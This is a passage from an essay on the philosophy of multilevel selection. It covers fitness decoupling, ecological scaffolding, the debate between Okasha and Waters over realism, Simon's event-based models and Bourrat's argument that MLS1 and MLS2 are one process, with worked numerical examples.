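One of their examples comes from cyanobacteria, many of which both photosynthesise and convert nitrogen from the air into a usable form. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that converts nitrogen. Some single-celled species solve this by photosynthesising during the day and converting nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows as a chain of cells, can do both at once because some of its cells specialise in converting nitrogen and exchange the usable nitrogen for carbon compounds from the other cells.

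They also find signs of a broken trade-off in the data from the bacterial mats. In most of the evolved lines, mats became more likely to persist but contained fewer cells. In two of the 14 lines, persistence improved without this loss. This is weak evidence, especially since the experiment was not designed to test the idea.

Trade-offs can also break when no new individual is evolving, for example when an animal evolves a new body plan. Bourrat and colleagues therefore treat a broken trade-off as a sign of a transition only if collectives have already formed. With this restriction, the approach seems more practical than looking for fitness decoupling, because researchers can measure traits such as persistence without following cells over many life cycles. But it gives no threshold at which a group becomes an organism.

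### Where the first group offspring came from

Neither approach explains how groups began to reproduce. By Lewontin's conditions, selection among groups requires that groups differ in how well they reproduce and that daughter groups resemble their parents. In animals, this resemblance depends partly on a germ line and on each body growing from one cell. These features are so complex that they look like products of selection among organisms. But that would mean selection among groups created the features that make it possible.

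Clarke calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and argues that Michod's model assumes features of complex organisms from the start. Rainey and Kerr likewise complained that the groups in the model can already leave offspring. Michod replies that the gene for a germ line is absent at first. In his account, the early groups produce different numbers of propagules only because they contain different mixtures of cells, and he does not count this difference as a new level of reproduction.

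His reply answers Clarke better than it answers Rainey and Kerr. The germ line evolves within the model, but every group grows from a propagule that an earlier group released, and in his example group fitness has a heritability of about 0.6 before the germ line appears. The model therefore explains how groups came to reproduce more reliably, but not how they began to reproduce.

Clarke's own solution is that transitions begin with simple mechanisms that can arise by chance. For example, cells may fail to separate after dividing, or thick surroundings may keep relatives close together. Such accidents make the cells in a group succeed or fail together, so selection can act on groups. More complex features such as germ lines can evolve later. *Single-cell adaptations shape evolutionary transitions to multicellularity in green algae* supports this by reporting that groups can form as a side effect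 of selection on single cells.

But clumps of cells still can't evolve as groups unless they produce new clumps. Rainey and Kerr proposed a life cycle in which cheats serve as germ cells. A more general solution is ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups reproduce before they have evolved any means of doing so. *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024) illustrates it with a model that Andrew Black, Bourrat and Rainey published in 2020. Cells live in separate patches of food and die when the food runs out. Occasionally, some cells disperse and settle in empty patches.

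Suppose a single cell founds each patch, and each patch has enough food for about 1,000 cells. A fast strain doubles every hour, so it uses up the food in ten hours and starves. A slow strain doubles every two hours and reaches 1,000 cells after 20 hours. If the wind carries cells to new patches every 20 hours, a slow patch can supply many cells and a fast patch almost none. If the wind comes every ten hours, a fast patch can supply about 1,000 cells and a slow patch only 32.

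Patches now have offspring that resemble them, even though no cell has evolved a way of helping its group reproduce. This requires only patchy food and occasional dispersal. It also helps if very few cells start each patch, because the fast strain would eat most of the food in a mixed patch. The myxoma virus evolved in similar circumstances, with rabbits serving as the patches and mosquitoes carrying the virus between them.

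The bacterial mats had a scaffold too. Each mat grew in its own container, and the researchers moved cells to fresh broth and replaced lines that had died out. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding*, the idea of scaffolding arose partly from a sense that the conditions in these experiments had some general importance. The 2014 experiment shows that groups can evolve traits that make their life cycle more reliable once something outside them makes them reproduce. Because the researchers supplied that outside cause, the experiment can't show how group reproduction begins in nature.

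Michod doubts that scaffolding is as new as its supporters suggest. They say it lets Darwinian properties emerge from entities that lack them, but he points out that the model, like his own, starts with cells that already vary, reproduce and inherit traits. He is right about the cells, but the patches reproduce only because of how the food is distributed and when the cells disperse. The scaffolding model therefore explains how group reproduction can arise, whereas Michod's model assumes it.

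Groups that rely on a scaffold depend on their surroundings. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism* describes simulated microbes in which altruism spreads only when food is scarce and cells also disperse. A sharp increase in food would let selfish mutants take over again. To become organisms, groups must eventually manage without the scaffold. *Individuality Through Ecology* calls this endogenization and gives the example of cells that evolve a material to hold themselves together.

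Other traits can make it harder for cells to go back to living alone. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) model traits that help cells in a group but harm them outside it. As these traits accumulate, cells lose more fitness by returning to single-celled life. In the model, this could stabilise a group, but Libby and colleagues don't explain why selection would favour the traits to begin with.

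A group of cooperating cells need not become an organism. In a later paper, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Okasha warns against assuming that cooperation tends to lead to a transition. Most lines of bacteria and other simple cells have never gone through one, and groups with an intermediate degree of cooperation may be stable. *Pleodorina*, which has a partial division of labour, need not be evolving into anything like *Volvox*.

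## Fact or choice of description: Okasha and Waters, 2006 to 2011

In his three stages, Okasha treats MLS1 and MLS2 as things that happen to a population. The stages make literal sense only if there is a fact about which kind of selection is occurring. Conventionalists about levels doubt that there is, and their best evidence is algebraic.

### The same pairs in two notations

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, consider a population with two types of organism, A and B. Each generation, the organisms gather in groups of equal size, copy themselves and die, and the groups dissolve. A biologist can describe this either by assigning fitness only to organisms and treating the group as part of each organism's surroundings, or by assigning each group a total output and recording how its members share it.

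For groups of two, the individual notation needs four numbers. An A leaves α₂ offspring if its partner is another A and α₁ if its partner is a B. A B leaves β₁ offspring if its partner is an A and β₀ if its partner is another B. (The subscript is the number of As in the pair.) The group notation also needs four numbers. Pairs with two, one and no As leave π₂, π₁ and π₀ offspring in total, and φ₁ is the share of a mixed pair's offspring that are As. To get from individual numbers to group numbers:

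π₂ = 2α₂, π₁ = α₁ + β₁, π₀ = 2β₀, φ₁ = α₁ / (α₁ + β₁)

And to get back:

α₂ = π₂ / 2, α₁ = φ₁π₁, β₁ = (1 − φ₁)π₁, β₀ = π₀ / 2

Two of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's examples show how this works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. In the tandem bicycle contest, two riders share 20 dollars if they finish in time. Their chance of winning is zero if neither wears special shoes, 50% if one does, and 100% if both do. The shoes cost a dollar. Let the payoffs be numbers of offspring, and let the As be the cooperators and the riders who buy shoes.

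| | Prisoner's dilemma | Bicycle contest |
|---|---|---|
| A paired with A (α₂) | 3 | 9 |
| A paired with B (α₁) | 0 | 4 |
| B paired with A (β₁) | 5 | 5 |
| B paired with B (β₀) | 1 | 0 |
| Total for two As (π₂) | 6 | 18 |
| Total for a mixed pair (π₁) | 5 | 9 |
| Total for two Bs (π₀) | 2 | 0 |
| As' share in a mixed pair (φ₁) | 0 | 4/9 |

Suppose that 100 As and 100 Bs pair up at random and form 25 pairs of As, 50 mixed pairs and 25 pairs of Bs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the As leave 150 of the 450 offspring, so their share falls from a half to a third. In the bicycle contest, they leave 650 of 900, so their share rises to 72%. Both notations give these totals. In the prisoner's dilemma, As in mixed pairs leave no offspring, so we can get the 150 by multiplying either the 50 As that have an A as partner by 3 or the 25 pairs of As by 6.

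The similarity between the two games is easier to see in the group numbers than in the other notation. In both games, pairs with more As have more offspring, and the As get less than half of a mixed pair's offspring. Sober and Wilson defined altruism by these two conditions in their 1998 book *Unto Others*.

The individual numbers show why the As spread in only one of the games. In the bicycle contest, an individual does better with the shoes whether its partner has them (9 against 5) or not (4 against 0). In the prisoner's dilemma, an individual does better by defecting whether its partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove that if groups form at random and one type always does better whatever its partner's type, that type takes over. They recommend switching back and forth between the two views, as one can see a duck or a rabbit in the same drawing.

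Geneticists already use the group notation without controversy, treating the two copies of a gene in an animal as a group of two. They usually assign fitness to the pair, that is, to the animal, and then work out how its offspring divide between the two copies. In a male mouse with one copy of the *t* allele, φ₁, the share of offspring that inherit *t*, is about 0.85.

### What the algebra leaves open

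The translation shows that the two notations contain the same information about who reproduces, so no count of offspring in such a population could support one over the other. This is a success for conventionalism, since biologists had often argued as if explaining altruism with groups and without them were rival theories.

But the individual notation still includes the groups, because α₂ and α₁ differ only in which partner an A has. If an A leaves more offspring with one partner than with the other, this is true in both notations.

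How the pairs form is also a matter of fact, not convention. If cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma pair only with cooperators, their 50 pairs leave 300 offspring and the defectors' 50 pairs leave 100. The cooperators' share rises to 75% instead of falling to 33%. A biologist using either notation needs to know how the pairs form, and has to find out by watching the animals.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith deliberately set aside whether group selection is a cause, which Sober and Wilson thought was the main question. In the earlier example of two groups of altruists, altruists left 2.16 offspring on average and selfish members 1.64. Sober and Wilson call it the averaging fallacy to conclude from this that altruists were fitter and so individual selection favoured them. Altruists did worse than selfish members in both groups, which the averages don't show.

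Boucher (2020), in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection*, reports that Sober and Wilson found Kerr and Godfrey-Smith not guilty of the crudest form of this fallacy. The individual notation keeps an A's fitness with each kind of partner separate, so the conflict remains visible. But Sober and Wilson complained that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's paper did not make clear that whether group selection has occurred is always a question of fact.

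The translation also covers only MLS1, since the groups dissolve every generation and π counts offspring members. For groups A and B in the earlier worked example, π is 30 and 20. One cannot work out from these values that A founded two groups and B founded four, because that depends on how the offspring divided up afterwards. One can therefore accept everything Kerr and Godfrey-Smith proved and still think MLS1 and MLS2 are different processes.

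### Okasha's realism

Okasha thought that whether MLS1 or MLS2 occurs is a matter of fact. In his 2006 book, in a line that Bourrat quotes, he called them "causal processes which either do or do not occur". He also discussed pluralism, the view that several accounts of the level of selection can be equally good, and traced it to three sources.

One source of conventionalism about levels is doubt about causes in general. Selection acts on groups when differences between groups cause some of them, or their members, to do better. If there are no facts about causes, there is no fact about whether this happens, but there is also no fact about whether smoking causes cancer. This doubt therefore gives us no special reason to be conventionalists about levels.

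Unclear hierarchies are also a good reason for conventionalism, but only about the populations that have them. A continuous stand of jewelweed has no obvious groups, and neither does Godfrey-Smith's grid. If there is no fact about whether some organisms form a group, there can be no fact about whether selection acts on that group. Kaplan, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review of Okasha's book, notes that Okasha expected borderline cases during evolutionary transitions, because collectives have to evolve from something that was not yet a collective.

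The last source is mathematical equivalence, as in Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's result. Equivalence does not establish that there is no fact about causes, because two formulas can give the same total even if only one of them divides it according to what caused it. In the cross-level byproduct among tall and short organisms, for example, Price's equation and contextual analysis give the same total change, but only contextual analysis shows that the groups have no effect.

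Boucher distinguishes "model pluralism", the view that one process can have several equally true models, from "unit pluralism", the view that selection really acts on several kinds of unit. He argues that we have to choose between realism and model pluralism, and that Sober and Wilson fail to combine them. He also rejects "local" pluralism, on which some cases have a factual answer and others don't. Rejecting it seems too strict for unclear hierarchies, because a question can have a factual answer in some cases without having one in all of them, just as a man with no hair is bald though there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is.

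Okasha was not a realist about every question of this kind. Kaplan quotes his conclusion that "there cannot be a fully general solution" to the problem of dividing an evolutionary change in MLS1 among its causes. Biologists have to look at how selection works in each case.

His example was a gene that cheats, as the *t* allele does. Suppose every organism passes on two gene copies in total, and a cheating gene accounts for 85% of them when paired with an ordinary gene.

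| | Partner is a cheating gene | Partner is an ordinary gene |
|---|---|---|
| Copies left by a cheating gene | 1 | 1.7 |
| Copies left by an ordinary gene | 0.3 | 1 |

Contextual analysis fits these numbers exactly with w = 1 + 1.4z − 1.4Z, where z is 1 for a cheating gene and Z is the share of cheating genes in the organism. The last term seems to show selection among organisms, even though every organism is equally fit. Okasha considered this result a mistake and preferred Price's equation for this case, though he preferred contextual analysis for the tall and short organisms.

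### Waters's toolbox

The philosopher Ken Waters thought that these verdicts undermined Okasha's position. At the start of the book, Okasha had presented Price's equation as capturing what is fundamental to all selection. Later he chose between Price's equation and contextual analysis, and between MLS1 and MLS2, by weighing their advantages in each case. Waters added that even Price's equation has several versions, which divide up the causes differently, and that none is uniquely correct.

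Waters concluded that evolutionary theory is a toolbox of models, and that biologists should use whichever suits their purpose without expecting any one to be right for every case. According to Bourrat, Waters also found Okasha's book ambiguous about whether MLS1 and MLS2 were two processes or two ways of modelling one process.

In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha accepted many of his critics' points, but not this one. Bourrat quotes his answer: "I insist that the difference is factual". Okasha admitted that our interests may determine which process we study, and therefore which models we build, but said they do not determine whether the process happens.

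This is a good answer about MLS1 and MLS2. A biologist interested in red organisms will model groups A and B differently from one interested in red groups. But B founds four groups and A founds two, regardless of who studies them.

That answer works less well for Price's equation and contextual analysis, because biologists apply both methods to the same births to measure the effect of groups. In the altruism example, the two methods measure slightly different things. If a group's members all became altruists, it would produce 1.8 more offspring per member for each unit of Z, since each altruist has 0.2 fewer offspring as a result of its altruism. A single organism that moved to a group with more altruists would gain 2 offspring per unit of Z, since its own behaviour stays the same. Price's equation uses the 1.8 and contextual analysis uses the 2. Both numbers are facts, and which one to call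 the effect of the group depends on what we want to know.

Waters's toolbox is therefore most convincing as a view about how to divide up a change. This view is a modest form of conventionalism. The encyclopedia entry *Group selection* (2013) similarly treats different definitions of group selection as complementary approaches to different questions.

Waters went further in a later paper. According to the University of Oslo's *The conceptual foundations of evolutionary theory*, he argued that the world has no general structure that spans all scales, so philosophers should stop looking for a single answer to questions such as "What is fitness?". One can keep several models in a toolbox without accepting this, because different tasks can need different models even if the world does have such a structure.

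Critics have also questioned whether we learn anything about nature by dividing up a cause. In an earlier dispute about selection on genes, Waters had argued that biologists can "parse" causes in more than one way. Lloyd and her colleagues replied in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* that he and Lloyd agreed that only one cause was operating in the models in question. Kaplan makes a related complaint about Okasha, pointing out that some method can always split a change into parts, so we learn nothing about the causes at work from being able to split it. This complaint doesn't apply to the 1.8 and the 2, because an experimenter could check both by changing the members of a group or by moving an organism.

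### Five questions about a herd

In *The Units and Levels of Selection*, Okasha observes that authors often agree about the facts of a case but disagree about the "true" unit of selection. One way to make progress is to replace the disputed question with several narrower ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does when it divides the wider debate about units of selection into four questions.

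Suppose 40 herds of goats live in a mountain range. In 20 herds, many goats stand guard against wolves, and in the other 20 hardly any do. Whether this is MLS1 or MLS2 depends on the answers to five questions.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do herds have parents and offspring? | Mark the goats and record where the members of each new herd came from |
| Do guarded and unguarded herds split or die out at different rates? | Count the splits and extinctions over many years |
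| Do daughter herds resemble their parents? | Compare the share of guards in each new herd with the share in its parent herd |
| Does the make-up of a herd change its members' fitness? | Move guards between herds and count the young that the other goats raise |
| Should we count goats or herds? | Decide what we want to explain |

Evidence can answer the first four questions. Even where parentage is a matter of degree, a biologist can report what percentage of a new herd came from its main source. That percentage is a fact, though we would have to choose how high it must be before we call that source a parent.

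The answers can also differ. If the goats mix every autumn but are safer in herds with more guards, there is MLS1 without MLS2, because the make-up of a herd affects its members' fitness but herds have no offspring.

Alternatively, suppose that guards have no effect on how many young any goat raises, but herds with many guards spread out more and so split more often. If daughter herds inherit their parent herd's share of guards, herds with many guards will become more common. This is MLS2, and a biologist could not detect it by counting the young that each goat raises. It would be odd to call the difference between these two cases a difference in description, because a biologist could discover which one was true and could be wrong about it.

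In many real herds, both kinds of multilevel selection would occur together. When wolves kill every member of a herd, for example, the members leave no more young and the herd goes extinct, so one event affects both collective fitness 1 and collective fitness 2.

A biologist cannot answer the fifth question by observing the goats. Suppose each herd starts with 30 goats and the biologist returns after ten years.

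| | Guarded herds | Unguarded herds |
|---|---|---|
| Herds at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Splits | 12 | 5 |
| Extinctions | 2 | 8 |
| Herds after ten years | 30 | 17 |
| Average size after ten years | 18 | 40 |
| Goats after ten years | 540 | 680 |

Guarded herds have gone from 50% to 64% of all herds, while the goats in them have gone from 50% to 44% of all goats. A biologist who wants to know why most herds have guards should count herds, and one who wants to know whether most goats will soon live without guards should count goats. Neither is mistaken, and more data would not make them agree on a unit.

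A realist could object that this leaves out the causes. Guarded herds might split more often because of their guards, or because they live in valleys with more grass. But that is also a factual question, and a biologist could investigate it by adding guards to some herds at random. After that, there seems to be nothing left to discover about the level at which selection "really" acts.

We can be realists about whether herds have offspring and conventionalists about whether to count herds, because these are different questions. Boucher's demand that we choose between realism and pluralism is therefore much less compelling here. Okasha is right that a biologist can find out whether herds multiply at different rates and whether they affect their members, and Waters is right that purposes determine what to count and, in some cases, how to divide up the result.

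### Splits and extinctions as events

A biologist who builds a model can also put off choosing what to count. In Simon's (2010) *A dynamical model of two-level selection*, individuals are born and die at certain rates, and groups split and go extinct at rates of their own. All of these rates can depend on the current state of the whole population, such as the size of each group and how many of its members cooperate.

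Take a herd with 5 guards and 15 other goats. Six kinds of event can happen to it.

| Event | Result | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| A guard is born | 6 guards, 15 others | 1 |
| Another goat is born | 5 guards, 16 others | 5 |
| A guard dies | 4 guards, 15 others | 1 |
| Another goat dies | 5 guards, 14 others | 4 |
| The herd splits | Two smaller herds | 0.1 |
| The herd dies out | No herd | 0.05 |

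With these invented rates, a herd has about 11 events a year, and a little under 1% of them are splits. A computer can draw a random waiting time and then a random event, update the herd and its rates, and repeat this for every herd over hundreds of simulated years. At the end, the biologist can count goats, herds or both. Simon also gives a version for large populations that replaces the random events with smooth change, described by differential equations.

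In Simon's models of cooperation, populations often settled into complicated mixtures of groups that differed in size, age and level of cooperation. A single average for the whole population would hide most of this variation. Simon (2012) then defined group selection by the long-term behaviour of such two-level populations and found that it was a strong force under a variety of conditions.

One can use these models to test how much the group events matter. One can run a simulation in which guarded herds split more often and die out less often, then rerun it with the same rates for all herds. If guards spread only in the first run, their success in the model required differences between herds in splitting and extinction. This result is clearer than a percentage from Price's equation or contextual analysis because it shows what would happen without those differences.

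How a group splits can matter as much as how often it splits. If a herd of 10 guards and 10 others splits at random, each new herd will have about 5 of each. If guards tend to leave with other guards, one new herd may be almost all guards and the other may have hardly any. The herds then differ much more, so selection among them can have a larger effect. *Group-level events are catalysts in the evolution of cooperation* (2016) includes this kind of sorting, called associative splitting, and selective extinction in a model of hunter-gatherers.

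A conventionalist could reply that a split is just some goats walking away from others, so a simulation that tracked every goat would not need splits as separate events. This is true, but the simulation would still have to produce the same splits at the same times to get the right number of herds. The more serious limitation is that the results depend on the rates the biologist puts in. Estimating these rates for the goats would mean watching enough herds for long enough to see a reasonable number split or die out, which could take decades if each herd splits once every ten years.

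## Bourrat's argument that the two kinds are one process, 2015 to 2024

After ten years, guarded herds made up 64% of herds but held only 44% of goats. Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, thinks such mismatches arise because biologists stop counting too soon or compare counts from different periods. In works published from 2015 to 2024, he argues that MLS1 and MLS2 are two perspectives on one process, and that Okasha was wrong to call the difference factual.

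Bourrat's argument has two premises. First, a collective consists wholly of its members, so nothing can happen to it unless something happens to them. Second, fitness means long-run success, which a biologist must measure over the same time and in the same environment for members and collectives. Bourrat concludes that a collective cannot do well in the long run unless its members do.

### Sexual and asexual species

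Bourrat began with the premise about time, which he also used against fitness decoupling. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, he concluded from it that selection of collectives is a by-product of selection on individuals. In his other 2015 paper, he applied this idea to one of Okasha's examples of MLS2.

Vrba had proposed an "acid test" for species selection. A case passes if selection among species opposes selection among organisms. Okasha thought sexual reproduction passed the test. A female that reproduces without a mate has only daughters, who can all bear young, while half the offspring of a sexual female are males. Asexual organisms can therefore multiply up to twice as fast. But sexual species adapt more quickly when conditions change, so they are less likely to go extinct.

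Bourrat objects that this compares organisms over one generation with species over millions of years. He expects the difference to disappear if both are compared over the same period.

| | Over one generation | Over millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Asexual ones do better | Sexual ones do better |
| Species | Asexual ones do better | Sexual ones do better |

Okasha had compared the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. Bourrat admits that biologists can't measure what is in the other two cells in practice, but he thinks the simplest interpretation is a single process that changes direction over time.

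This is a good objection to the test. If selection seems to go in opposite directions only because the periods differ, the test can't establish that there are two processes. But the objection doesn't establish that there is only one, because the reproductive disadvantage of producing males and the risk of extinction are different causes, and a count after millions of years reflects their combined effect.

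Bourrat limited his argument to the version used by Okasha and Michod, who distinguished MLS1 from MLS2 only by how they measured fitness. He noted that in Damuth and Heisler's original version, MLS1 concerns a trait of members and MLS2 a trait of collectives, and that on this version it might be right to call MLS2 a different process.

### Wholes and their parts

Philosophers call the premise about composition "mereological supervenience". A herd's average speed, for example, can't change unless some goat speeds up, slows down, joins or leaves. Anyone who denied the premise would have to say that herds have properties with no physical basis.

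In *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat (2024) connects the premise with an argument from the philosophy of mind. If brain activity fully explains why you raised your hand, it seems redundant to add that your decision caused it. Likewise, if the births, deaths and movements of goats fully explain why a herd succeeded, selection among herds may seem to add nothing to the explanation.

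Okasha accepts that herds depend on goats but denies that selection among herds depends on selection among goats. In the earlier case where guards affect only how often herds split, each split consists entirely of goats walking away from other goats. Yet the goats don't differ in fitness, so there is selection among herds without selection among goats. Bourrat reports that Sober agrees.

Bourrat replies that this can't continue. If some herds keep splitting more often than others but their goats leave no more young than other goats do, those herds shrink until they can't split any more. Altruists also couldn't take over a population while the groups they belong to disappeared. He concludes that the fitness of members and the fitness of collectives are always linked, even when nobody knows how.

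### Gardner's reproductive value

Gardner had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by a different argument. He wanted to "abolish the distinction" between MLS1 and MLS2 and thought biologists could do so by using the reproductive value of offspring instead of their number.

A young honeybee queen may found a colony, while a worker usually leaves no offspring. A simple count of offspring ignores this difference, so Gardner sorts individuals into classes that differ for reasons other than their genes, such as age, sex or caste. The reproductive value of a class is its expected contribution to the genes of distant generations. He calculates it by assuming that none of the genes in question affects fitness, to separate the advantage of being a queen from the advantage of having a certain gene.

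A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values. Every offspring organism belongs to one daughter group, so adding up the values by organism or by group gives the same total. The red group described earlier left two groups of 15, and the blue group left four groups of 5. Suppose organisms in the smaller groups have twice the reproductive value because they have more food.

| | Red group | Blue group |
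|---|---|---|
| Offspring members | 30 | 20 |
| Value of each member | 1 | 2 |
| Total, adding up members | 30 × 1 = 30 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Value of each daughter group | 15 | 10 |
| Total, adding up daughter groups | 2 × 15 = 30 | 4 × 10 = 40 |

The two totals always agree because the value of each daughter group is just the value of its members, so this method is a refined way of counting members. A biologist who wants to know why most groups are now blue still has to count the groups, four blue and two red. Gardner has given "group fitness" a single meaning, but he hasn't shown that there is only one thing to explain. In *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, Bourrat accepted Gardner's solution only for some cases.

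Gardner also found that his approach poses a problem for selection on groups. He calculates selection separately for each class, so the unit in his equation is often only part of a group, such as all the workers in a colony, whereas MLS2 treats the whole colony as a single unit that can produce daughter colonies.

Goodnight published a critical commentary, and Gardner replied in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*. Among other things, Goodnight objected to Gardner's use of breeding value, the sum of the average effects of an individual's genes, as the trait under selection. A gene's effect may depend on which other genes accompany it, so the same set of genes can have a different breeding value in the next generation. Gardner answered that these changes belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, not to selection. This answer keeps his equations valid, but it doesn't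 help a biologist predict what will happen when the groups change.

Goodnight also objected that Gardner had used Price's equation instead of contextual analysis, and so would find group selection even when organisms don't interact. Gardner considers this an advantage. If some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, he accepts that part of the selection for eyesight occurs between groups. He thinks Price's equation picks out the selection that adapts groups, while contextual analysis picks out the selection that adapts individuals to their groups.

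In the same reply, Gardner complained that some of the studies Goodnight cited define group selection by the founding and extinction of groups, and others by a group's effect on its members. He pointed out that these definitions often lead to different conclusions about whether group selection is occurring, and in which direction. He took this as evidence of confusion, but it is also a reason to keep the distinction he wanted to abolish.

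### From the MLS2 equation to the MLS1 equation

In 2023, Bourrat made his case with Price's equation. He assumed that all collectives start at the same size and that offspring members have the same trait as their parents. As before, Z is the average trait of a collective's members, and ω and Ω are its collective fitness 1 and collective fitness 2, each divided by the average for all collectives. The MLS2 version of Price's equation is

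change among collectives = Cov(Ω, Z) + E(Ω ΔZ)

This is the equation for the four plants, with collectives in place of plants. In the second term, ΔZ is the difference between a collective's average trait and that of its daughters, and collectives with more daughters count for more.

The MLS1 version has the same form:

change among members = Cov(ω, Z) + E(ωc)

Here c is the change in a collective's average trait that results from some of its members leaving more offspring than others.

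Okasha's treatment has nothing to connect ω with Ω. Bourrat connects them by writing each quantity in the MLS2 equation as the corresponding MLS1 quantity plus a difference:

Ω = ω + D

ΔZ = c + d

He interprets D and d as measurement errors. In his view, a biologist who counts members usually does so over a shorter period than one who counts collectives, and therefore in an environment that only partly overlaps with the other. D is the resulting error in the collective's fitness, and d is the change inside the collective that the shorter count missed. If we put these into the MLS2 equation and multiply out, we get

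Cov(ω, Z) + E(ωc) + Cov(D, Z) + E(ωd) + E(Dc) + E(Dd)

The first two terms are the MLS1 equation. The other four come from the differences.

To see what each term does, suppose there are two equally common kinds of colony, each starting with 100 cells. Some of the cells are sticky.

| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky cells at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Cells at an early count | 600 | 400 |
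| Sticky cells at the early count | 70% | 15% |
| Daughter colonies later | 8 | 2 |
| Sticky cells in the daughter colonies | 65% | 15% |

At the early count, 480 of 1,000 cells are sticky, so their share has fallen from 50% to 48%. But the average share of sticky cells in the daughter colonies is 55%. The six terms account for the difference.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(ω, Z) | Colonies with more sticky cells have more cells at the early count | +0.06 |
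| E(ωc) | Sticky cells become less common inside colonies before the early count | −0.08 |
| Cov(D, Z) | Colonies with more sticky cells do better at founding colonies than their early number of cells would suggest | +0.12 |
| E(ωd) | Sticky cells become still less common after the early count | −0.03 |
| E(Dc) | The earlier decline matters more because it was steepest in the colonies that founded the most colonies | −0.01 |
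| E(Dd) | The later decline matters more for the same reason | −0.01 |
| Total | | +0.05 |

The first two terms add up to −0.02, the change at the early count. Adding the other four brings the total to +0.05, the change among colonies.

The algebra is correct, but it can't show that D is an error, because any number equals any other number plus the difference between them. A person's weight in kilograms equals their age in years plus a difference, but this doesn't make age a poor measurement of weight.

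Nothing changed inside the red and blue groups, so only two terms are left. Cov(ω, Z) is +0.10 and Cov(D, Z) is −0.27, which add up to the fall of 0.17 in the share of red groups. The D term arises only because the daughter groups differ in size, not because anyone counted the organisms too early.

Bourrat also assumes that the errors are unrelated to ω. This seems doubtful, because dividing its offspring into fewer, larger groups may make a parent do well by one measure and badly by the other. The expansion holds without this assumption, but whether D is an error depends entirely on his premises, especially the claim that the two kinds of fitness agree in the long run.

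### An exception, and why it can't last

Bourrat allows one exception to that claim. Suppose types A and B each start with one collective of 100 members. In each generation, type A doubles its number of collectives and triples its number of members, while type B triples its collectives and doubles its members. Type A is then fitter by collective fitness 1, and type B is fitter by collective fitness 2.

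| Generation | Collectives of type A | Members in each | Collectives of type B | Members in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 32 | 759 | 243 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,767 | 59,049 | 1.7 |

After ten generations, type A has about 58 times as many members as type B, but type B has about 58 times as many collectives. If this continued, the two counts would diverge further.

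It can't continue, because two generations later type B would have less than one member per collective. Starting with a million members per collective would only postpone this to generation 35. After that, the number of type B collectives can at most double each generation, because the number of type B members only doubles.

Type A's collectives, by contrast, grow by half in each generation, and eventually they will run out of food or become too large to hold together. Then either they must split into three instead of two, or their members must stop tripling. Either way, the number of members and the number of collectives will grow at the same rate.

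This is because the number of members always equals the number of collectives times their average size. Suppose a collective can have anything from 10 to 1,000 members. Growth in average size can then increase the number of members at most a hundredfold, over any length of time. Over ten generations, this could let members multiply up to 58% faster per generation than collectives. Over 100 generations the limit is 4.7%, and over 1,000 it is less than 0.5%.

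The red and blue groups are subject to the same limit. If they kept multiplying as they did in the first generation, the blue groups would have less than one member each after four generations. Bourrat is therefore right that the two rankings can't disagree forever if the size of collectives is limited.

### Does one long-run rate mean one process?

Households and people are linked in the same way. A household has at least one person and rarely more than twenty, so over many centuries the number of households and the number of people must grow at nearly the same rate. But having a child and moving out of one's parents' home are different things. If young adults start to leave home earlier, the number of households rises without any extra births, and it can rise even while the population falls.

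Likewise, guards that make a herd split more often without adding births affect only one of the two processes. Herd size limits how long this can go on, but splitting and birth remain separate processes. A necessary link between two rates therefore doesn't show that they have the same causes.

Bourrat could reply that a split is just the movement of goats, so births and splits are both part of the same history of the goats. This is true, but Okasha could accept it. Damuth and Heisler had already said that neither MLS1 nor MLS2 represents the whole process. Little disagreement remains if "one process" just means everything that happens to the members. But MLS1 and MLS2 can be two processes, even in a population made up only of goats, if processes differ whenever their causes and effects do.

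Eronen and Ramsey require less for multilevel selection than either side in this dispute. In *What are the ‘levels’ in levels of selection?*, they argue that it needs only that members belong to collectives and that both "separately undergo natural selection". Bourrat would question what "separately" can mean here, since the collectives are made of the members.

His argument also depends heavily on his definition of fitness. If fitness is the long-run growth rate and the size of collectives has limits, then it follows by arithmetic that the fitnesses of members and collectives agree. Damuth and Heisler define fitness by numbers of offspring and don't require a long run. A long-run definition can miss shorter-term differences in growth. Tumour cells, for example, may outgrow their neighbours for years before they die with the patient. Their long-run fitness is zero, which doesn't explain why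 the tumour grew.

Bourrat wrote in 2015 that there is no best period over which to measure fitness. In 2023, he added that no single measure works for a whole transition from cells to organisms, because each stage permanently changes the environment. A cell that specialises in reproduction may do well inside a body, but it would have lost to ordinary cells before there were bodies. He therefore proposes a separate fitness for each stage, based on how fast a type would multiply if the conditions of that stage lasted.

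This makes the definition more reasonable, but it also makes the long run hypothetical. The two kinds of fitness give the same result for what would happen if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but they can give different results for what did happen, which is often what a biologist wants to explain. Equal growth rates also don't make a type's share of the herds equal to its share of the goats. If guarded and unguarded herds both doubled every ten years from now on, guarded herds would always be 64% of the herds and contain 44% of the goats.

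### Species, and parts that are not members

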